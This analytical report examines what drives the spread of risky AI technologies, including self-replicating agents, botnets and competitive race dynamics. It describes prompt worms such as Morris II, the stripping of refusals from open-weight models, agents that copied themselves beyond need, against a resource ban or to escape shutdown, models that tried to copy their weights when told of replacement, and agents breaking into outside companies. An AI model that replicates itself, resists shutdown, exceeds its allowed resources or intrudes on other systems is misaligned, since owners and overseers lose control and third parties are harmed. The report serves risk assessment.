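# What determines whether risky AI technologies, including self-replicating systems, spread

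## What it means for an AI technology to spread

Diffusion is the spread of a technology to new users, makers or machines, by any route. It usually takes a long series of human choices. For example, a hospital buys a scheduling program, a rival firm writes its own version, and a student downloads a free copy.

Some software spreads without those choices. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without human input. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. No hospital chose to run WannaCry. Somebody released it once, and each further machine cost the attacker almost nothing. A self-replicating AI system would spread the same way, by setting up working copies of itself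 that can do the same in turn, without human help.

A regulator or vendor can intervene at every sale of a product that people choose, but can stop a self-replicating system at the source only before its first launch. After that, they have to secure the machines it might reach. Human choices still affect the spread at that stage, but most of them were made earlier, such as when a manufacturer shipped a device without a password or an owner didn't install an update. A patch for the flaw that WannaCry exploited had been available for months before the worm struck.

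### The parts of an AI system

A trained AI model is a file of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The file's size depends on how many of these numbers, also called parameters, it contains. At two bytes each, 9 billion parameters take up 18 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

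Inference means running a trained model to get output, as opposed to training it. When someone asks a chatbot for a recipe, the computer that works out the reply is doing inference.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run, such as the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Customers use Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by sending requests to the companies' servers through an API, which lets one program call another, and they receive only the answers.

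An agent is a model connected to tools and run in a loop so that it can carry out multi-step tasks by itself. For example, an agent planning a trip searches for flights, compares them, fills in the booking form and checks the confirmation. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. In this example, the harness connects the model to a web browser and stores the travel dates between steps.

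Harnesses spread separately from weights, and a better one can make an old model more dangerous. Guan and colleagues suspect that small models did badly in earlier hacking tests mainly because they had too little technical knowledge, and that a harness makes up for much of this by giving them the relevant facts when they need them. If they are correct, a risk assessment made when the weights are released can become outdated as harnesses improve.

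### Four routes

AI technology ordinarily spreads when users adopt it. A person or firm opens an account and gets access to the model, while the weights stay on the vendor's servers. Both buyer and vendor have to agree, and the vendor can later end access by closing the account.

In independent rebuilding, a developer uses knowledge of a technology to make its own version without copying the original. It learns that the technology is possible, reads the published methods, hires people who know the work and trains its own model. The developer and whoever pays for the hardware decide whether to do this. The original maker cannot veto that decision, so the technology can spread even if the maker guards its weights perfectly.

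Copying an existing system means copying its weights and sometimes its harness. The developer may choose to publish the weights, someone with access may leak them deliberately or by mistake, or a thief may steal them. In every case, the copy runs without the vendor's supervision. Guan and colleagues point out that a commercial platform's refusals and rate limits don't affect a model running on somebody else's machine. Refusals trained into the weights are copied too, but they are easy to remove. EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models, found that "basically any strategy you Google for removing safeguards from a model works", as Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026) reports.

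In self-propagation, a running system makes the next copy and transfers whatever that copy needs to work. After the first launch, no person decides whether to make further copies. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes launches in which a person deliberately deploys a replicator from those in which an agent starts copying itself on its own initiative.

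These routes reinforce one another. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) note that an AI worm could carry its weights along or download them again from a public site. If it downloads them, the developer who published the weights has supplied the worm's main component. An assessor who considers only self-propagation, and not what other people have already released, will underestimate the risk.

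### What exactly copies itself

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) sets a strict standard for self-replication. Without human supervision, the agent must put a complete, working replica on other machines, including its weights, its application code and the software needed to run them. A system that meets this standard is a weight-based replicator, meaning that it copies its own model weights to each new machine and runs them there, so no company can stop it by closing an account.

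The large size of a self-replicating AI system makes it slower to copy and easier to detect. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, thinks that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new host would almost certainly reveal the system. Uploading 100 gigabytes would take about 22 hours on a home connection with an upload speed of 10 megabits a second.

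An API-based replicator copies only its instructions and harness, not the model's weights, and calls a model hosted by a company. The harness is often a free download, and the instructions that distinguish one agent from another may come to 50 kilobytes, which the same home connection would send in 0.04 seconds. But every copy depends on an account that somebody pays for or has stolen, and the company hosting the model can refuse to serve it. Refusing is less effective if the agent can switch to another provider.

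A malicious prompt can spread between AI assistants without copying any AI system. In 2024, researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and Intuit demonstrated Morris II, an email whose text made an AI email assistant leak personal data and repeat the same text in outgoing mail for the next assistant to read (Elgan, *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*). In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. The researchers ran Morris II only in a controlled test, so *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats it only as proof that such an attack is feasible.

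Such a prompt reaches only assistants that are already running, so the remedy is to change how people set them up. In *AgentWorm* (2026), a later attack of this type, the agent software's own isolation feature ended the spread.

| | What it copies | Where the model runs | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-based replicator | Weights, harness and instructions | On the machines it has taken over | No central party; defenders must remove every copy |
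| API-based replicator | Harness and instructions | On a company's servers | The company that hosts the model |
| Malicious prompt | A piece of text | Wherever the victim's assistant already runs | Whoever operates or builds the assistant |

Real designs don't fit neatly into these categories. In the worm that Guan and colleagues built, a hijacked machine with a powerful graphics processor runs the model, and weaker devices send it their queries. Zhou and Freeman split a single model across 15 television boxes, each of which does part of the computation.

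Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, told Engadget that "self-replicating" is "somewhat of a misnomer" because the system does not put a full copy of itself on each device. He expects that a real AI botnet (a network of hijacked devices run for someone else's purposes) would install a small coordinating tool that takes its instructions from elsewhere in the network.

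Bailey is right about the single device, but the network as a whole could still grow without human help, which makes it hard to contain. His objection does affect how copies should be counted. If one working copy occupies 15 boxes, then 15 newly hijacked boxes amount to one new copy. Anyone estimating the reproduction number, the average number of working copies one copy makes before it is removed, has to count groups of that size, because a count of infected devices will overstate the growth.

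Reports of self-replication can also mislead when the model that does the copying differs from the model that gets copied. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so Air and colleagues had them install a Qwen model instead. Success at that task is evidence of skill, but it produces another copy of Qwen rather than of the model that did the copying.

### Capability and propensity

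Air and colleagues divide self-replication into capability, whether a system would succeed if it tried, and propensity, whether it would try.

*RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides the ability to self-replicate into four parts. The agent must obtain its weights, get itself running on new computers, acquire money or computing power for more copies, and keep its access while evading human control. According to the institute, a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but a model that passes them all might still be unable to combine them.

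Some systems need to do less to spread. An open-weight model doesn't need to steal its weights, because they are already public, and a system running on hijacked devices doesn't need to earn money for hosting. A developer whose safety case relies on a model's failure to steal weights or earn money should check that the model would need to do those things to spread.

The evidence on models' propensity to replicate is more limited. Air and colleagues cite two earlier experiments. In one, Zhang and colleagues gave models access to a computer cluster and put them under operational pressure, and over half of the models attempted to replicate. In the other, Meinke and colleagues told frontier models that they would be replaced, and some sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server. UK AISI infers from research of this kind that the main barrier to replication in the wild may be models'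 capabilities more than their inclinations. A few arranged scenarios are weak support for that inference. They show that models can attempt replication, but not how often an agent would do so during routine work such as processing a customer's invoices.

How much propensity matters depends on who launches the system. A criminal already has a motive, so the only propensity that matters is the model's tendency to refuse. Refusals were common in the tests by Air and colleagues, where the largest Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs, and the published success rates exclude those runs. But someone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. To spread by accident, without anyone asking it to copy itself, a system needs both the capability and the propensity.

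### Three cases

Three systems, each of which spreads mainly by different routes, show how the distinctions work in practice.

One example is a commercial autonomous agent, sold by subscription, that answers a firm's email, writes its code and pays its suppliers. The model runs on the vendor's servers. The technology spreads as customers adopt the agent and as competitors build their own versions, which they do as soon as it sells. Customers give such an agent passwords, cloud accounts and a means of payment, which is most of what a self-replicating system that accesses its model through an API would need, although self-propagation seems unlikely in this case.

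A frontier model that needs a data centre is a resource-intensive system, meaning that training or running it takes more computing hardware than most actors can afford, so few developers can rebuild it. Anyone who stole the weights would still have to find somewhere to run them, and so would the model itself if it tried to spread.

The remaining case is a small self-replicating system that runs on hijacked household devices. No such system exists yet, but devices it could run on are already being hijacked. A botnet named Kimwolf infected more than 2 million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that owners cannot patch many such devices and can only throw them away. Zhou and Freeman believe that small weight-based replicators may become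 possible soon after the end of 2026, with a population that doubles over a period of days.

Outside experts disagree about how seriously to take this. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the work. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said that the likelihood was unknown, "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". Tom's Hardware points out that the one model that reliably completed the replication sequence was far too large for the devices, and the models small enough to fit could not finish it. A replicator small enough to run on these devices is therefore still a forecast, though one based on a real botnet.

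### The questions an assessor asks

The same questions apply to all three cases, though their weight shifts from one to the next.

1. Who wants the technology, and for what? The commercial agent needs thousands of paying customers. The small replicator might need one criminal.
2. Does competition force its use? A firm that would rather wait may find that its rivals have left it no choice.
3. What does it cost to build and to run, and who can pay? Cost restrains the data-centre model far more than it restrains anything that runs on stolen hardware.
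4. How do copies get out? A developer may publish the weights, lose them through a leak or have them stolen, and it cannot call back a file that others have downloaded.
5. Can the spread start by accident? Here propensity matters, along with how much access people have given the system.
6. Would it keep growing once it had started? A population of replicators grows only while the reproduction number stays above 1.
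7. Which control acts on which route? Closing accounts can stop an API-based replicator, and it does nothing about a weight-based one.

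## Judging who wants the technology and for what

Buyers want a technology for what it does, and the property that makes it dangerous may not make it more useful to them. A firm that gives an agent a year of invoices to reconcile may want it to run for days, start helper agents for parts of the job and rent more servers when the workload grows. But the firm has no use for an agent that keeps copying itself after the invoices are done, on machines the firm doesn't control.

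An assessor can test whether customers want a dangerous property by imagining the same product without it and asking whether they would pay less. If so, a safer product won't displace the risky one. If not, the property will spread only if it comes with something they do want. Self-replication is mostly the second case, since a firm would probably pay more for an agent that could not copy itself without permission.

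### Why the market might never supply a self-replicator

Software that copies itself is hard to sell because the first customer's copy makes more copies for free, the seller may be liable for what those copies do, and nobody can end the service when the contract runs out. A few hobbyists might want it for its own sake, but not enough of them to create a market.

Nanotechnology, the building of machines at the scale of molecules, went through the same argument two decades ago. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman had pointed out that such machines could make many identical copies of a product. That led to the idea of production systems that cheaply expand their own capacity, and then to the fear of "grey goo", tiny replicators that multiply out of control. Phoenix and Drexler (2004), in *Safe exponential manufacturing*, replied that useful production doesn't need self-replicating machines.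 A factory can make the parts of a second factory without containing any machine that moves about, feeds on natural materials or mutates. People would decide on each doubling of capacity, and ten doublings would still turn one factory into 1,024. A free-roaming replicator would be very difficult to build and of little benefit to its builder. Phoenix and Drexler worried more about weapons, which would be easier to make and more likely to attract investment.

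Cloud computing already resembles a factory. An operator can use separate control software to start a thousand copies of a program and delete them all an hour later, so the program itself doesn't need to be able to copy anything.

Weak demand is good protection against a risky property only when that property is expensive to add. A molecular replicator would need extra machinery that no customer would pay anyone to develop. A commercial AI agent, however, already has most of what it needs to copy its own harness, and its developer has to do extra work to prevent that, so weak demand is poor protection against self-replicating agents.

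### When replication comes with features people pay for

People bought the television boxes in the Kimwolf botnet to watch free video. According to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026), unofficial Android TV boxes cost between $40 and $400, and sellers often advertise them as a way to stream subscription video without paying for it. Many come with hidden software that rents out the owner's internet connection to strangers. Hardly any buyer would have paid for that software, but it spread because it came with a product they wanted.

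Agents could spread replication in a similar way if customers pay for a service that keeps running under pressure and the agent copies itself to keep it running. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would do this without being told to replicate. They put agents in charge of a service on a cluster, a group of servers managed together by one piece of software. They tested 21 configurations of models from Alibaba, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Some models were tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each configuration had ten trials in each of two settings.

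In the load test, the agent had to keep its queue and response time within healthy limits. The researchers simulated a surge that tripled the response time, which three running copies of the service could handle. In the termination test, an automated process kept removing copies of the service to free up resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. To pass, it had to set up a separate service with at least three copies, outside the shrinking group. In both tests, the researchers instructed the agent to take "appropriate measures" without mentioning copying.

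Adding up the results for all the configurations gives these totals:

| | Load test | Termination test |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations that copied themselves at least once | 18 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Trials with any copying | 157 of 210 | 131 of 210 |
| Configurations that made more copies than needed at least once | 14 of 21 | 11 of 21 |
| Trials with more copies than needed | 71 of 210 | 67 of 210 |

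Nearly all of the models in this experiment replicated, and over half did so excessively. Air and colleagues' summary that over half of the models attempted to replicate therefore understates the copying.

Much of the copying in the load test is what large websites do when traffic is heavy. Kubernetes, the software that ran the cluster, has a standard feature that adds copies of a service when load passes a threshold and removes them when it falls. The agents did the same job, usually with the cluster's ordinary scaling command. In 86 of the 157 trials with copying, they stopped at what the task needed. Claude Sonnet 4 scaled to exactly three copies in every trial. The agents also had hints, since they could read an operations manual, and in one log an agent opened a file of scaling commands. An assessor who heard only that 18 of 21 configurations replicated without being asked would be alarmed,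 though much of this copying is a service that cloud customers routinely buy.

Ordinary scaling doesn't explain the other 71 trials. An administrator normally sets a maximum for an automatic scaler, but these agents had to judge when to stop. Qwen 2.5 72B overshot in all ten of its trials. In one run, a small Qwen model scaled up an unrelated service that the researchers had planted as a distraction, to five copies and then ten, while its own service stayed overloaded. That looks more like incompetence than a drive to multiply, but the extra copies take up server capacity in either case.

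A variation on the load test is more worrying. Zhang and colleagues told four models that they could not consume any cluster resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself altogether, and OpenAI's o4-mini went from nine trials in ten to two. But Qwen3-32B still copied itself in nine trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in all ten, although the paper's text describes the Claude models as a group as perfectly compliant. It is hard to rescue an overloaded service without using any resources, and these two models continued the task at the expense of the ban. A customer who wants an agent that completes its task whatever happens is asking for something close to this behavior.

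In the termination test, the agent was working against a decision to shrink its service, which looks less like ordinary scaling. Agents built a separate service of the required size in 25 of the 210 trials. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in nine trials out of ten, although it never overshot in the load test. This is weak evidence of a wish to survive, because the researchers told the agent that continuous availability was its "primary mission" and scored escape as success. It is better evidence that a model's restraint in one assignment doesn't carry over to another.

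None of this amounts to a fully self-replicating system. The copies stayed inside one cluster, where an administrator could delete them, and the experiment didn't test whether the copies would copy themselves. The copies of the commercial models also relied on an API. A fixed limit on the number of copies would have prevented nearly all of the excess.

Large firms usually set such limits, but Zhang and colleagues argue that many individual developers don't, and that they run agents with full permissions on their own clusters. They mention one user whose misconfigured agent kept adding copies indefinitely, without giving a source. So the experiment supports a modest version of the by-product argument, that features people pay for can lead to copies that nobody requested and that are sometimes forbidden. Whether those copies spread further depends on the permissions in place.

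### How much people want autonomous agents

The by-product argument matters only if many people run such agents. OpenClaw, the most visible case, is an open-source harness that anyone can download, connect to a model of their choice and leave running on their own computer. Its developers published the first code on November 25, 2025. By February 15, 2026, it had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code (Willison 2026). It soon passed 250,000 stars and overtook React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages (Tianzhou, *OpenClaw Surpasses React to Become the Most-Starred Software Project on GitHub*).

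A GitHub star is a bookmark that people can add with one click without installing the software, so the figures measure attention better than use. Willison's example of the hype was the company AI.com, which had paid $70 million for its web address and advertised an easy version of OpenClaw during the Super Bowl. Visitors to the site could only reserve a name.

The attention didn't last. HK01's *OpenClaw 2.0上最大更新 AI Agent預設GPT 5.6及支援多人協作*, a Chinese-language article on the release of version 2.0 later in 2026, reports that many users had left the project and that its followers had spent months asking whether it was dead. Yet by the project's own count, 933 people contributed to that release, 569 of them for the first time, and their changes made up about half of all those the project had ever accepted. Writing code takes more commitment than starring a project, though coding agents have made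 it easier. Most likely, a smaller group of people wanted the software for work after wider interest had faded.

The new version also gives some idea of what that group wanted. The developers simplified installation and let users share a running session with colleagues, neither of which is related to replication. But the new installer can reuse a person's existing ChatGPT or Claude login and find models already stored on the computer. This saves an ordinary user an afternoon of setup, and it would also make it easier for an API-based replicator to switch providers.

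### What botnet operators sell

The same test applies to criminal demand, because criminals also buy technology for what it does. Krebs on Security reports that Kimwolf's operators made money from hijacked devices by installing other people's apps for a fee and by selling distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it fails. They also sold residential proxy bandwidth, which routes a customer's traffic through a stranger's home connection so that it seems to come from an ordinary household. Buyers used the bandwidth for advertising fraud, breaking into accounts and copying the contents of websites in bulk.

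One reseller, Maskify, charged 30 cents per gigabyte, according to a follow-up by Krebs on Security (2026). Synthient, a company that tracks proxy services, called this far cheaper than any other provider. If each of two million devices relayed one gigabyte a month, which is less than an hour of high-definition video, sales at that price would bring in $600,000 a month before the resellers took their share. Synthient also saw people behind Kimwolf offering bandwidth for cash up front, and thinks the money helped pay for servers and outside programmers, which would mean that customers were financing the botnet's growth.

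The usual estimate of the Kimwolf botnet's peak size is two million devices, but this is rough. The Chinese security firm XLab counted at least 1.8 million. SecurityWeek reports that Synthient saw about 12 million internet addresses a week but put the number of devices at just over 2 million. Home connections often change addresses, so counting addresses can overstate a botnet's size several times over. Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* (2026) gives a lower figure of more than one million.

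Some customers and sellers are outside the criminal underworld. In July 2026 the FBI seized hundreds of web domains associated with NetNut, a proxy service run by the Nasdaq-listed Israeli company Alarum Technologies. According to Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026), security firms had linked NetNut to a botnet of at least two million devices. Demand for household internet connections is evidently large enough to support a listed company.

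### Would a criminal want a system that directs itself?

Operators who sell a botnet's services need devices that follow commands. Customers who pay for an attack choose its target and time, so a system that acted on its own plans would serve them poorly. In December 2025, after repeated attempts to take down their control servers, the operators of the Kimwolf botnet moved part of the control system to a public blockchain so that they could regain contact with their devices. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* describes Kimwolf and three other botnets that together held more than three million devices. All four were competing for the same vulnerable machines, and a replicator that ignored its owner would compete for them too.

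The operators also don't need AI to grow their botnets quickly. Benjamin Brundage, Synthient's founder, watched Kimwolf recover from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days after one takedown. It used conventional software and a weakness in a single proxy company's service. The company appears to have fixed that weakness since. This could create demand for AI, because an operator who has lost a way in would pay for a system that finds the next one without help.

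Another motive is to evade the police. Authorities seized the control infrastructure of all four botnets in March 2026, and Canadian police arrested an Ottawa man in May on suspicion of running Kimwolf. Investigators had connected him to it through internet addresses, account details, payment records and messages, according to Krebs on Security's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026). A system that needs no orders has no control server to seize, and whoever launched it could avoid contacting it afterwards. But anyone who sells its services still has to advertise and collect money, which leaves the same kinds of records. The advantage is therefore greater for someone who wants to cause damage and expects no income.

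A government might accept less control over a system that has to work where its operators can't reach it, such as inside an isolated network. But a self-replicating system that chooses its own targets could spread to the government's own hospitals and to its allies, and each new copy gives defenders another chance to capture and study it.

Most criminals and states would probably prefer a system that finds and takes over new devices by itself but waits for orders about what to do with them. If the operator goes to prison or loses contact, the system stops receiving orders but keeps spreading, even though the buyer wanted a tool they could control.

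### Telling real demand from hype in the three cases

Publicity is easy to generate, so an assessor should look for signs that people will give up or risk something to use the technology. One sign is that customers keep paying after the novelty has worn off. Another is that they trust a product with passwords and money and leave it to work overnight, which is a better guide than the number of downloads. In illegal markets, where nobody publishes accounts, the useful signs are a going price, repeat buyers and rival sellers.

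Demand for the commercial autonomous agent is real, though OpenClaw's history suggests that early attention exaggerates it. An assessor would learn more from the vendor's renewal figures than from its sign-ups. The assessor would also want to know how many customers let the agent start helpers or rent servers without approval. Those customers could end up with copies they never wanted, and their number can grow even while total sales are flat.

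Demand for the frontier model in a data centre is mostly demand for its answers, and agents add to that demand. OpenClaw 2.0 uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by default in new OpenAI set-ups, and its documentation treats the choice of model as the first defense against malicious prompts. The documentation cites a contest with 272,000 attacks on agents, in which an attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. HK01 reports that attacks succeeded 0.5 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.3 percent against the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Figures like these give an agent's owner a reason to pay for a strong hosted model, but they give almost nobody a reason to want the weights. The exceptions are rival developers and governments, which are motivated more by competition than by customers.

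The small self-replicating system has no price, no sellers and no known buyers, and headlines about it show interest only in the forecast. The hijacked devices it would run on have a proven market, but conventional botnets already supply that market cheaply. An assessor should watch for signs that this is changing, such as proxy prices rising because operators can't replace the devices they lose, or people on criminal forums offering money for software that breaks into new machines on its own. The lack of a market is less reassuring than it would be for a product, since one criminal could be enough to launch a replicator.

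## Judging whether competition forces its use

Competition may lead a developer to deploy a technology that it would rather nobody had. Suppose two companies sell agents that ask the customer before spending money, and both think it is a bad idea to let agents spend without asking. Each also expects to lose customers if its rival's agent finishes a job overnight while its own waits for an answer, so both may end up selling agents that do not ask.

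### A game with two developers

A simple game shows how this happens. Each company can deploy the technology or abstain, and gets an invented score for the result. A higher score is better for that company.

| | B abstains | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A deploys | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to deploy a risky AI technology. If B abstains, A's payoff is 5 for deploying and 3 for abstaining. If B deploys, A's payoff is 1 for deploying and 0 for abstaining. Deploying is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both deploy and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had abstained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Warning the companies about the danger won't help, because they already prefer both abstaining to both deploying.

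A penalty can help if the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection times the fine, is large enough. Deploying gains a company at most 2 points (5 instead of 3), so an expected penalty above 2 makes abstaining the better choice in every case. A fine of 10 with a one-in-four chance of detection gives an expected penalty of 2.5. A lone deployer then gets 2.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 it would get by abstaining. If the chance of detection drops to one in ten, the expected penalty is only 1, and deploying alone is again the better choice. The fine would then have to exceed 20 to deter deployment.

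If the expected penalty is between 1 and 2, a company still gains by deploying when its rival abstains, but does better to stay out when its rival has already deployed. With a penalty this weak, the first company to deploy could therefore take the market.

The penalty also has to apply to both companies. If only A faces it, A abstains and gets 0 while B deploys and gets 5. This is the usual objection to regulating AI in only one country.

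In the game, the companies choose once and can't make a binding agreement. Suppose instead that they face the same choice repeatedly and can see what the other did last time. Each could abstain until the other deploys, then deploy in every later round. A company that deploys first gains 2 points immediately but loses 2 in every later round, when it gets 1 instead of 3. Abstaining is then at least as good as deploying if there is always at least an even chance of another round. This arrangement fails if the companies can't see each other's choices.

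### Racing to be first

Developers also choose how carefully to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of disaster.

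A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", e. An enmity of 0 means the team doesn't mind who wins, and an enmity of 1 means it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the safety level at which no team could do better by changing its own choice. The calculation is easiest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s times e, where s is the safety level and e is enmity. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, and each of n teams has a one in n chance of winning. The gain equals the expected loss when se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity mean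 less safety. A larger μ means more safety, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

The other cases take more algebra, but the formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
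| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Surprisingly, the race in this model is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, since it will probably lose otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can see how close the runner-up is and keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. Whether private or public knowledge is more dangerous depends on the model's parameters, and public knowledge can be safer when enmity and μ are both low.

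Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

AI companies still have reason to disclose some information to one another. In the repeated game, each company must be able to see whether its rival is keeping to an agreement, whereas the danger in the race model comes from knowing how close the rival is to winning. An inspector could confirm that a company had stopped a training run without revealing how good its model was. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement requires.

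The race model makes strong assumptions: there is one prize, every team competes for it, skimping on safety always makes a team faster, and teams can't drop out or be fined by a government. Its highest risk figures also require each team to consider a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe, which is hard to believe of two companies selling office software but easier of two hostile states. The model is most useful for seeing which changes would raise or lower the risk, since its percentages don't measure any real race.

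### Selection for systems that are hard to remove

Competition could also favor a dangerous property that no developer chose. Dan Hendrycks makes this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) summarizes it. Natural selection needs variation, a way for traits to pass to later generations, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems can meet all three conditions because developers make many versions, build new ones from those that did well, and drop those that customers abandon.

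Traits that help a system spread may harm people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* calls a trait "selfish" if it expands an AI's influence at the expense of humans, whether or not the AI intends anything. One of its examples is an AI that reduces human control by helping people develop systems that are more intelligent but harder to interpret. An agent could also become so entangled in a firm's records and payments that nobody dares to remove it.

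A small difference in removal rates can have a large effect over time. Suppose 10 percent of firms using agents have one that is hard to remove, and 5 percent of those firms drop it each year. The other 90 percent have one that is easy to remove, and 20 percent of them drop it each year. If both kinds attract new customers in proportion to their existing customers, the hard-to-remove agent's share rises to 38 percent after ten years and 78 percent after twenty. This can happen without customers asking for an agent that resists removal or developers designing one for that purpose.

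The argument depends on the difference lasting for many rounds. A vendor of hosted agents can replace every copy overnight, removing a bad trait along with the old version. Developers and regulators can also select for systems that are easy to shut down, as farmers select animals for docility. The argument is therefore stronger where nobody controls which versions survive. It applies better to models that people run on their own machines than to a subscription service, and it would apply best to a population of self-replicating systems, provided that the copies varied and passed on their differences.

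### Technologies that people have refused

People have often delayed or refused technologies with real value, although these arguments can make adoption look inevitable. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, made this case in a 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. The group later collected examples of what it calls resisted technological temptations, including human cloning, genetic engineering of people, geoengineering and nuclear power.

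Some of these refusals were costly. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023, when energy prices were high and neighboring France was keeping its own. In 2019, a Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison for creating the first gene-edited babies, even though a country might hope that editing its children's genes would give it healthier workers. No worldwide enforcement body forced either country to act this way.

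Scientists have also slowed down their own work. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Biologists were competing for discoveries and prizes, but they largely observed the halt until a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where scientists agreed on safety rules. The experiments then resumed, and the technology later became the basis of a large industry.

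The examples are not equally strong evidence. Reactors are expensive to build, so cost explains some of the resistance to nuclear power. A gene-edited child would take decades to give a country any advantage, while a better coding agent can win customers within a week. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a large secret program, which shows what can happen when rivals can't check on one another. Together, the examples show that competition doesn't always force a technology's use, but they give less support to the idea that restraint will hold when a technology brings quick benefits and is easy to hide.

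Grace also questions whether AI developers are in an ordinary arms race, since the technology might kill whoever wins. The two-developer game can be changed to reflect this. Suppose that a company deploying alone bears so much of the resulting harm that it gets 2 points instead of 5. If its rival abstains, it should now abstain too, because 3 is more than 2. If its rival deploys, it should still deploy, because 1 is more than 0. Both companies abstaining and both deploying are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do.

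If a company thinks its rival will abstain with probability p, abstaining is worth 3p on average and deploying is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so abstaining is better when p is above one half. Two companies that would both prefer to wait could therefore race because each thinks the other is racing, and a credible sign of restraint from one could stop both.

In the original game, trust has the opposite effect. A company gains 2 points by deploying if its rival abstains and 1 point if its rival also deploys, so trusting the rival to abstain makes deploying more attractive. Anyone who says that a race exists only because companies believe in it has to show that the companies' interests resemble those in the revised game.

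### What competition did to AI companies in 2026

In 2026, the AI industry provided some evidence for both sides. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The best strategy in the two-developer game is similar, since a company that abstains while its rival deploys gets nothing.

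Within months, however, companies paused some of their work. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that uses feedback to improve a model's behavior) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems, announced on August 31 that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

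OpenAI said that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the inference being monitored. A rival that skips the monitoring saves a large amount of computing, which suggests that safety does slow a developer down, as the race model assumes.

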